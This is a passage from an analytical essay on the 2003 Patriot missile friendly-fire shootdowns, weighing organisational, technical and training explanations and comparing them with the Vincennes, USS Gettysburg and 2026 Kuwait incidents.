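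Alpha Battery's officers examined the data on the second F/A-18 that night and held their fire, so people with enough time could follow the instruction. But the director may not have thought he was firing. If Hawley is right that the director only wanted the launchers ready, he skipped a check he expected to have time for later.

The point about evasive action is weaker. A turning track should have been a strong warning, since a ballistic missile does not swerve, but White reportedly began to evade only after he saw the Patriots coming, less than 10 seconds before they hit. The argument also depends on the track being White's aircraft. If it was a ghost, it might not have turned recognisably.

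An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, but a spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the recommendation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, which was part of the reason they took 20 months to appear. Alternatively, the director may have been reprimanded. The Army normally treats a general's reprimand as an administrative measure, so the spokeswoman could have left it out when she talked about discipline. Hawley does not say what happened to the recommendation. He thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

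White's father, Dennis, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished either. He told The Washington Post that he did not hold "these young men responsible".

Individual failings also do not easily explain why two groups of soldiers, 10 days apart, accepted the same kind of false label. An inquiry can miss a common cause if it looks only at the crew. Ding gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The 153-page official report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's air defence system. Ding says military officers usually staff such inquiries and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

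### Normal accidents

In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually produce accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because, even if rare, they follow from the system's ordinary characteristics.

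Normal accident theory includes a dilemma about authority. In a tightly coupled system, a small fault spreads quickly, so somebody at the centre needs to be in charge. In a complex system, the people closest to the fault may be the only ones who understand it, so they need freedom to act. These needs conflict, which makes a system that is both complex and tightly coupled hard to organise. Patriot had trouble with both central and local control. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to fire but lacked the wider air picture, while the command post near Karbala had authority over several batteries but depended on their radars.

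Ding illustrates the theory with a false alarm from 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Somebody had inserted training data just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the message numbers in the training data happened to continue the sequence in the real traffic. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to test for that combination.

If the Patriot shootdowns were normal accidents, as Hawley and Scharre both call them, they should have come from unexpected interactions that happened too fast for the crews to understand. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well. Because of the standby order and automatic mode, an order to prepare to fire caused the system to fire. Each decision made some sense by itself, and the danger came from a measure meant to prevent another accident.

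The false track may have been another such interaction. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army "had never planned on having this many Patriot batteries operating together". The magazine also reported that two PAC-3s killed White. If correct, this removes one doubt about Hawley's explanation, which requires a missile with its own seeker, as the PAC-3 has. Postol told the magazine that a seeker should have searched only a limited area around its expected target, and that missiles had made large course corrections to reach friendly jets. If the seeker had searched a smaller area, a false track might have done no harm.

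Perrow's theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well. The Patriot crew had little time, and several faults did combine. An undetected transponder failure made the aircraft look more like a missile and removed the crew's means of checking. But Ding objects that the Army already knew about Patriot's identification problems, and Scharre says that testing had revealed this particular misclassification. Perrow's theory can allow for known faults that combine in an unforeseen way. Still, a jet coming in to land with a broken transponder is not much of a surprise, since IFF failures happen and air forces have procedures for them.

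The theory's main weakness is that almost any accident in a complicated system can be made to fit it afterwards. It doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so one shootdown in Iraq would have fit it as well as five. It also treats coupling as a property of the system, but some of Patriot's coupling was a choice, since automatic mode was a setting and Alpha's officers gained time by waiting.

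### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations, such as those running air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, operate hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. Researchers who study them think that how an organisation behaves can make up for much of the danger in its equipment.

Such organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. They study small failures before these grow into large ones, and can move authority up or down as the situation requires. Experienced people on the front line may depart from a procedure that is about to cause harm. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness", a phrase he takes from the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. In his judgement, Patriot units lacked it in 2003 and still lacked it in 2017.

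The Army had plenty of warnings that it did not act on, which supports his explanation. An Army briefing from July 2003, obtained by Government Executive, stated that exercises and tests in the region had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. It also cited "too many points of failure". The Army had also failed to tell units in Kuwait about the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had seen. A wary organisation would probably have passed on that warning, narrowed the missile criteria for Iraq and told crews what a misclassified jet looked like. Some of those measures needed no new technology, so this is a strong explanation for the Tornado shootdown.

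The evidence from the F/A-18 shootdown is more mixed. Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss within days, as a high-reliability organisation should. Their mistake was to introduce the standby order without making sure that everyone who gave orders to the launchers understood how it interacted with automatic mode.

Alpha Battery held off obeying its order to launch, much as the theory recommends. But letting soldiers depart from orders is useful only when they depart from the right ones. Alpha's delay probably saved one pilot, but that same night other soldiers broke the launch procedures shortly before White's death. Ding describes a similar problem aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. Its captain did not understand some of the steering system's automated functions, and partly for that reason had got used to running it in a backup mode that removed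 built-in safeguards.

Ding also points out that researchers developed the theory largely from operations where safety did not have to compete with other priorities, such as flying outside combat. A controller who is unsure about a landing can usually send the aircraft round again, but a Patriot crew who wait to be sure about a missile may lose their radar or the soldiers they are protecting. Hawley admits that people find it hard to stay wary all the time, and that several of the organisations he admires had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent services.

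### Did operators have a say too late?

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they mostly concern what happens once a military has a system in service. He describes three ways the waterfall model's late feedback can lead to accidents.

First, designers may build controls that are hard to use. Hawley said that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. Second, developers may not learn how soldiers will use the system. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot's clock had drifted while the system ran continuously for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. Third, testers may find a fault so late that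 nobody is willing to change the design.

His theory predicts that the faults behind an accident were predictable but left uncorrected. Scharre and the Defense Science Board describe largely this pattern in the Tornado shootdown. Ding traces it back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software. In 1983, a congressional watchdog had already complained that the Army wanted to go ahead with production "even though test results identified major problems". If soldiers and programmers had worked more closely together, they might have produced missile criteria that units could easily adapt to a particular enemy.

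The prediction fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Ding himself accepts that developers would have struggled to discover the ghost tracks. The symbols on the screens were clear but wrong, and there is no evidence that bad screen design confused either crew.

A larger problem with the timing explanation is that Patriot had been in service for nearly 20 years by 2003 and had received several major upgrades, so a fault that testers found too late for one version could have been fixed in the next. Hawley writes that software upgrades never fully addressed the misclassification problem, and that the Army's users went along with the developers' "apparent lack of urgency". That sounds more like a failure to act on information than a failure to get it in time. Telling the crews about the fault would not have required a software change.

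The Army's MANPRINT programme, which began in the mid-1980s, was meant to solve the problem Ding describes. When Hawley reviewed its work on Patriot, he found that the early assessments dealt mainly with displays, controls and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Soldiers who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", so asking them earlier might not have revealed that they trusted it too much. When tests did show operators in difficulty, the development team often blamed isolated training problems that somebody could fix later, but mostly nobody did. Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism, writing that it had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room".

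Ding's comparison is also too small to isolate the effect of waterfall development. He studied three accidents, all involving systems built in roughly that way, and one success, the planning software the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and made fixes within 12 hours. He did not study waterfall systems that worked safely. The process that led to Patriot's mistakes also produced its defence against Iraq's ballistic missiles.

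### What the manufacturer, the Army and the family said

Akiko White sued Raytheon in February 2007 for negligence and breach of warranty, saying that malfunctions like the one that killed her husband had happened "with alarming frequency", according to Reuters' *Woman Sues Raytheon Over Iraq Friendly Fire Death* (2007). Her side's press release, *Widow of U.S. Naval Pilot Shot Down by Friendly Fire in Iraq* (PR Newswire), accused the company of having "knowingly disregarded" the problem.

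Raytheon responded that the Army had set acceptable limits for Patriot's ability to identify targets, knew about the system's limitations and chose to take it to war anyway. It also said the Army had concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. Finally, Raytheon cited decisions made above the operators, such as placing the batteries in a "novel and untried configuration" and leaving the airspace open to friendly aircraft.

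The family said that Raytheon had known about the misidentification problem before the war, and Raytheon said that the Army had known. Both claims could be true. As a defendant, Raytheon had a strong interest in blaming its customer, but its claim matches the Army's own briefing. Riggs's story of the Raytheon employee who shouted at a crew not to shoot, which The Register (2004) also quoted, suggests that the company's field staff knew about false targets too.

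Who knew what also mattered in law. American courts protect a military contractor from claims over its equipment's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. Without this protection, contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government, which has immunity for such decisions. Raytheon said it could not prove that it met these conditions without using state secrets. Because Stearns dismissed the case on that ground, no court decided whether the design was defective or whether the soldiers' conduct had broken the causal link between the design and White's death.

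Raytheon's spokesman, Guy Shields, told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls the Defense Science Board had found, in identification and in sharing information across the coalition, "transcend just the Patriot". That was fair, but the board had also criticised Patriot itself. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the magazine that he did not think Raytheon had really understood how its software worked. He also blamed Raytheon's customer, the military. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2003 that if Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement", which commanders were responsible for writing.

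The Army praised Patriot's wartime performance and said it was correcting the problems. It has never published an account of how it divides responsibility among its operators, its commanders and its contractor.

### Which explanations compete?

Many of these explanations are compatible because they concern decisions that different people made at different times. Ding presents his theory partly to explain how the conditions in the other two theories arise. In his account, poor development can leave a military with a needlessly complex system and make it harder for even a careful unit to run that system safely.

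| Decision or fault | Who could have changed it | Approximate time they had |
|---|---|---|
| Software that could mistake a descending jet for a missile | Raytheon and the Army's developers | Years, if Scharre is right about the testing |
| No warning to crews about misclassification | Army trainers and commanders | Years, on the same condition |
| Missile criteria not narrowed for Iraq | Army planners and the battery's headquarters | Weeks |
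| Standby order combined with automatic mode | Army commanders and the battalion | 10 days |
| Shot at the Tornado | The battery's crew | A minute at most |
| Failure to stop the missiles fired at White | The tactical director | About 10 seconds |

Any one of several of these changes might have prevented a death on its own. Blaming one cause therefore does not reduce the blame due to another, so finding the software at fault does not clear the people who deployed it in the war without a warning.

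The theories conflict over what was avoidable. Perrow's followers would expect a system like Patriot to kill friendly airmen sooner or later, even with excellent crews, whereas high-reliability researchers would expect excellent crews and commanders to prevent most such deaths. The Tornado shootdown supports the high-reliability view, because the fault was probably known and simple precautions were available. The false track near Karbala supports Perrow's view, although soldiers had seen enough ghost tracks by then to know that something was wrong.

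Ding and the high-reliability researchers also disagree about where to spend money. He would start with how the Pentagon develops software, and they with the people who use it. Hawley wanted both, and warned against blaming operators too much for problems that began with developers, trainers and commanders years earlier. His warning seems right for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had neither the knowledge nor the time that those people had.

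The tactical director's responsibility is harder to judge. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, he had been explicitly told to check the track, and he may have disobeyed that instruction. But whether he had a real opportunity to follow it depends on what he thought his order would do, and his account has never been made public.

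## What was changed afterwards, and did it work?

The fastest remedy came during the war. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, according to Hawley. From then on, a battery could engage only a target that the Air Force controlling authority had specifically approved.

This went further than the standby precaution and removed the self-defence exception that had applied to the Tornado. The decision passed to people who might have better information, such as the AWACS track that reportedly identified White's aircraft as friendly.

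No Patriot fired again during the war, so none hit another friendly aircraft. The batteries also had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Hawley calls this lucky, because in his view the order "took Patriot out of the fight". The rest of the war therefore gives little evidence about the order, and does not show whether Air Force controllers would have recognised a false track or approved a real engagement quickly enough.

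### Could approval arrive in time?

Postol's analysis of the ghost tracks reproduces a slide by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command that gives some idea of the time available. The slide shows how long a warning took to reach troops on the ground, not how long it took to get approval to fire.

For an Al Samoud or Ababil-100, both short-range Iraqi missiles, the slide lists about 40 seconds for the missile to clear the horizon and appear on the data network, 20 seconds to get a good track, 40 to assess it and issue a warning, and 30 to alert people by pager. The missile lands three to four minutes after launch, so these 130 seconds leave the troops between 50 and 110 seconds to take cover. The slide also gives an "actual total warning" of 30 to 45 seconds. If that figure applies to the short-range missiles, the warnings took longer than 130 seconds in practice.

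Approval to fire has to arrive earlier than a warning does, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If a battery has a good track after 60 seconds, as on the slide, it still has to prepare and fire the interceptor. Bertuccelli estimated that selecting a launcher and loading the interceptor with data takes about 20 seconds, and this example assumes another 30 seconds for the interceptor's flight. If the enemy missile lands after three minutes, 70 seconds remain for everything else. If assessing the track takes 40 seconds, the battery has 30 seconds to send a request through the battalion to the Air Force and get an answer. With a four-minute flight, it has 90 seconds. An Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud, takes six to seven minutes to land, which makes approval much more practical.

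Approval also depends on working communications, which both batteries had lacked at times. Echo Battery lost contact with its command post the day after White's death. According to Riggs's sources, its crew still had authority to fire then, so either the Air Force had not yet given its order or the order had not reached them. A battery that obeyed the order while out of contact would have had to let a real missile through.

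### More control for the operators

The Defense Science Board also wanted to give people more control, specifically the soldiers in the battery. Its 2005 summary recommended a protocol with "more operator oversight and control of major system actions", which would require changes to software, displays and training. The board also called for a fix to Mode 4 IFF, better sharing of the air picture and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time, so commanders could not count on keeping Patriot out of air defence.

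Giving operators more control over firing takes less time than checking with the Air Force, but it helps only if they have some reason to disagree with the computer. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without slowing it much. He also wanted commanders to tell them which aircraft were likely to fly over. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that information.

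Raytheon spokesman Guy Shields told SpaceNews that the board's findings confirmed Patriot had performed as designed. This is consistent with the board's objection, which was to the design itself.

### British remedies and a new IFF mode

The RAF Board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry of Defence published five. They included more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned airspace use and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command then added three of his own. He wanted an IFF check with a controller after take-off, a cockpit warning in the Tornado for any IFF failure, and better liaison within the air operations centre.

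The check and the warning complement each other. A check after take-off can catch a fault already present, as ZG710's may have been, but not one that develops over enemy territory. A cockpit warning can catch both, unless it fails along with the IFF, as ZG710's reportedly did.

In May 2004 the ministry said it was implementing the recommendations. Britain could change its own aircraft and procedures, but not Patriot's missile criteria or the training of American crews. To address those, the Board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the United States did.

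The longer-term answer to Mode 4's problems was Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. It was already in development in February 2004, when the Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing on it. In 2017, the Army was still testing a Patriot software release meant to improve how the system identified aircraft. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, listed better Mode 5 identification and fewer false tracks among the release's aims. Its detailed results are classified, so the public cannot tell how much either improved.

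Mode 5 still relies on a working transponder, so it would not have helped the Tornado if its IFF had no power.

### What the later tests found

The Army calls its major Patriot software releases post-deployment builds, or PDBs. PDB-6 included improvements based on lessons from the Iraq war, according to DefenceTalk's *Full Range and Capability of Affordable Patriot Weapons System Demonstrated*. The table summarises DOT&E's conclusions from the operational tests of PDB-6 and the next three releases.

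| Release | Operational test | Performance | Operators and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | Mixed against aircraft and cruise missiles; much better than in 2002 at working with other air defence systems | More work for some operators; some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | Better against some threats, worse against others | System too complex for operators' abilities and training |
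| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Better against some threats, worse against others | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Hit all five targets; overall, comparable to PDB-7 or better | Training still inadequate; new problems with how people and equipment worked together |

The five targets in the PDB-8 test were three short-range ballistic missiles, one medium-range ballistic missile and one cruise missile. Patriot was supposed to hit all of them, so a perfect score does not measure the risk to friendly aircraft.

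Training was the most persistent problem. DOT&E's 2014 entry on the system, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, reported that there was no money to fix the training and that management had accepted the risk that poor training might affect the operational test assessment. DOT&E did not say whether anyone had considered how poor training might affect combat. In 2018 DOT&E was still describing "long-standing shortfalls" in training.

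The PDB-7 test may have understated how well crews in the field would perform. According to DOT&E, many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to units about to deploy, leaving many inexperienced users behind. The deploying units presumably benefited, but the transfers also show how quickly a unit could lose its experienced operators.

The tests were slow to reproduce the conditions of 2003. DOT&E reported in 2010 that PDB-6.5 was the first release testers tried on two linked simulators, which let them show a battalion the combined air picture from two batteries. In 2006 DOT&E asked for simulators that could model IFF, and it was still asking in 2011.

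In 2017 DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, a request it had made in 2005. It also wanted testers to launch targets without warning at some point in a long window. If a crew know roughly when a target will appear, the test cannot show whether they would be alert after hours of nothing happening.

The Army also went years without completing a required flight test of Patriot against an anti-radiation missile. DOT&E reported in its 2006 entry that the Army had obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but that the target went to a higher-priority project. The Army rescheduled the test for December 2007, according to the 2007 entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, but DOT&E still listed it as outstanding ten years later. The test was meant to check Patriot's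 self-defence and the accuracy of computer models, but better data on how such a missile flies might also have helped the Army distinguish one from a descending jet.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events went "off-script" and operators faced situations they had not seen or trained for. He does not say how many there were, so it is unclear whether they had become less common. But his account fits DOT&E's repeated finding that crews were unprepared for complex engagements.

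### Can training make better supervisors?

Hawley credits the Army with some improvements. It accepted that Patriot is not always right, and it added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach trainees how to query the system to check its classification of a track.

He thought these changes were too limited. The Army had mostly added them to the old courses without making the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. This may help explain the errors in tests that did not follow the script. A crew that has practised the Tornado case may recognise a similar mistake, but not necessarily a new kind.

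The Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences later sponsored a study of how to train Patriot crews for supervisory control. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system and the trainers averaged 13. The researchers asked each soldier to rank eight possible problems by how much they could harm a mission, with eight points for the worst.

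The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest, with an average of 6.9 points, followed by trouble combining information into a picture of the situation, with 5.6. Automation bias came second from last, with 3.0. Most of the soldiers ranked it low, saying the Army had stressed its dangers so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire.

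This could mean that the training had worked, or that the soldiers underestimated their own bias. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about automation bias more than the others did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may be more aware of the danger, but the groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparisons. They also found that automation bias can come from ignorance as well as from too much trust. For example, operators who do not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar may not realize that its output is wrong.

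The soldiers also disagreed about mode awareness, which means knowing what mode the system is in and what it will do next. It averaged 4.3 points. Some dismissed the problem because their training covered it, while others ranked it higher because a mistake could cause fratricide, as the tactical director's apparently did in 2003.

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, as well as which controls to use, and having crews talk through difficult scenarios away from the consoles. They also recommended teamwork training, cross-training crew members in one another's jobs, and standard measures of supervisory skill. Standard measures would help because examiners often judged crews by the outcome, such as whether they had destroyed the missile or avoided fratricide, and a crew can get a good outcome by luck.

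The researchers measured soldiers' opinions and watched nine training sessions and reviews. They did not test whether crews trained in the new way made fewer mistakes than other crews, so it is unknown whether the seven changes would reduce errors. The study also leaves the problem of boredom largely unsolved. Deployed operators typically work 12-to-24-hour shifts but rarely practise such long watches at home.

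### A shared air picture

The Defense Science Board had hoped that the new Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) would give crews a wider view. Each battery was to have three radars covering all directions and close links to other air defences, and Patriot was due to become part of MEADS by about 2015. But by 2011 the Pentagon had decided not to field MEADS, so Patriot crews had to wait for another solution.

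The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot radars and launchers to Sentinel air-surveillance radars and command posts over a single network, so a battery no longer has to depend on its own radar alone. If two Patriot radars interfere with each other and create a false track, a Sentinel covering the same airspace might show nothing there. But the network still has to match tracks from different radars correctly, which the coalition's systems did badly in 2003. If it matches them wrongly, a false label could spread to more people and look more convincing.

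The Army split the main operational test of IBCS into two phases in January 2022 because of known software deficiencies, and testers found more during the first phase, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. The programme changed the software before the second phase, which ended that October. DOT&E gave its assessment in a classified report, which informed the April 2023 decision on full-rate production. In 2024 DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate its corrections.

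A follow-on test ended on 2 October 2025 with a flight test against two manoeuvring cruise missiles. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes the flight test as successful. That month the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, said the Army was deploying production equipment to Europe and the Indo-Pacific (EDR Magazine, *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test*, 2025). As with PDB-8, success against missiles does not show how often the system would mislabel a friendly aircraft.

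The Army is also developing a new radar that will work with IBCS and Patriot's interceptors and cover all directions at once. DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 entry, *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, judged the radar "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and move. Testers did not have enough data to assess how well it worked against ballistic missiles or survived anti-radiation missiles. The Army has postponed the decision on full-rate production to late in fiscal year 2028.

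Better links could also make outside approval faster, because the person deciding could see the same tracks as the battery. It is unclear whether a battery still needs that approval in 2026. Hawley wrote in January 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. However, Drzymala and colleagues, whose study began around the same time, mention that operators had to understand "self-defense criteria", which suggests crews were still preparing for situations in which they might fire to protect themselves. The rules can differ between campaigns, and the United States treated its rules for the battery that killed White as a state secret.

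## Do people make fewer mistakes when they identify the target themselves?

Most of the remedies that followed the 2003 shootdowns gave people more say over whether Patriot fired. They help only if people identify targets better than the software did. The Patriot cases are a poor test of that, because the computer had put a false missile symbol on the display before anyone in the crew had judged what the target was. Other shootdowns are better tests, including some where people misread correct information from their equipment and others where the person who fired could see the aircraft.

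### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it.

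The ship had Aegis, an automated air defence system that Scharre later compared favourably with Patriot. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation in 1988, had the system's data tapes, which showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily since take-off. But people in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, had told the captain that the airliner was descending towards them and speeding up.

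An early misreading of the IFF had prepared them to believe this. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After that, the others expected to see an F-14. Fogarty's report called the result "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress fitted the data to the attack they were expecting.

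The crew had some reason to expect an attack. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and its crew had not fired back. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing that the aircraft approaching his own ship might be a threat.

The Vincennes crew would have been right to believe their computer, whereas a Patriot crew would have been right to doubt theirs. Teaching operators to trust the system less would therefore not have helped in both cases.

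The machine also contributed to the mistake, though. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, and no display showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read the altitude, wait, read it again and compare the two numbers, all during a gun battle. Ding objects to inquiries that clear the software because it performed as specified. In his view, software can pass every technical requirement and still fail by not meeting its users' needs. Vincennes is a good example because the right answer was in the computer, but the crew could not easily see it.

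Another ship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, decided the aircraft posed no threat. He was not in a gun battle, and nobody on his ship had to decide whether to fire. The two crews disagreed, and this is one of the few cases where two crews judged the same target at the same moment.

### Two helicopters that pilots looked at

A fighter pilot who flies past a target and looks at it relies much less on a machine than an operator who identifies it from a display. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, and then shot them down, killing 26 people (Newdick, 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*).

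The pilots had not expected friendly helicopters there, and their IFF queries had received no usable reply. The leader flew past and called the helicopters Hinds, a Russian-built type that Iraq used. Scott Snook, an Army officer turned organisational researcher, reports in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that the wingman replied "Tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters. The leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

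The pass gave the pilots some evidence that did not depend on classification software, but not much. They were flying fast past camouflaged helicopters in a valley, and they already had an idea of what they would find. The wingman's reply was also weaker evidence than it sounded, much like the second battery's report near Karbala.

### The cruiser and the returning jets

The closest modern parallel to the loss of the Tornado happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

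Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night, after American strikes there. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the findings. The cruiser's crew misidentified the jet as another cruise missile and fired on it. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18F saw another of the ship's missiles turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile had deactivated before impact. According to a reposted Business Insider article, Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

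In both the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, a friendly aircraft was returning to base, IFF did not identify it, and the crew that fired was watching for missiles. The Tornado's transponder had failed, but in the Gettysburg case the fault was in the ship's IFF system. Operators told investigators that the system had failed repeatedly and in several ways, sometimes displaying out-of-date replies and sometimes not displaying replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4. The Navy later found that the fault affected Aegis ships in general.

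The operators on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The Washington Times reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. An operator who doesn't know that IFF is broken will count a missing reply against the aircraft, even though it is not evidence either way.

Other sources of information had also failed. The data link between ships and aircraft had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The cruiser had limited its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and had restored it only shortly before the engagements. The surveillance aircraft's radar was also having problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen.

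Even so, the investigators thought the captain had enough evidence to get it right, and found the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also wrote that it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". A Navy statement quoted by Janes lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up, and if necessary insisting, when they think someone senior is making a mistake.

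According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval history blog Station HYPO, one operator correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. If that is accurate, someone on the ship caught the error, but the correction never reached the captain. The blog is a weaker source than the investigation, and its writer hedges the point.

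People were slow to stop the shooting as well. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's staff first learned of trouble when its lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft where the supposed missile had been. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

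The Gettysburg case is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a human decision would have saved the Tornado. An experienced captain made the decision on Gettysburg, with a room full of people to advise him, and still made the same kind of error. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software and has started 15 training initiatives, so it evidently regards both the machine and the people as at fault. It is hard to say which mattered more. A working IFF display would probably have prevented the shot even with the same crew, but a crew who knew the display was broken might also have prevented it.

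The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times describes the change of command as the end of a standard two-year tour, so it may not have been a punishment.

### Which weapon hit the F-15Es over Kuwait?

On the third morning of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time of the shootdowns as 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington (7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait). It attributes them to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but does not name a weapon.

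The public evidence points to a fighter, although early rumours blamed one of Kuwait's Patriot batteries. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) quotes one unnamed American official who said that the pilot launched three missiles, and another who said that several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. A video that appears to show the engagement has an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E in the same frame. Newdick cautions that nobody has authenticated it, but he thinks it shows a shot at visual range, probably with a heat-seeking Sidewinder. He also thought the damage in an earlier video looked like the work of a small air-to-air missile.

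Some later accounts, such as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), state as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the aircraft down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in the version of 5 October, says only that friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the report about the F/A-18 uncorroborated. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 probably fired all three missiles, but neither government appears to have publicly confirmed it.

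If so, a person was involved in every shot. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the pilot selects the Sidewinder with a switch on the controls, the radar locks on to a target, and the system points the missile at it and displays a cue to shoot. The missile does not launch until the pilot presses the trigger. The computer helps with aiming and range, but it does not determine whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy. The former pilot thought one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three.

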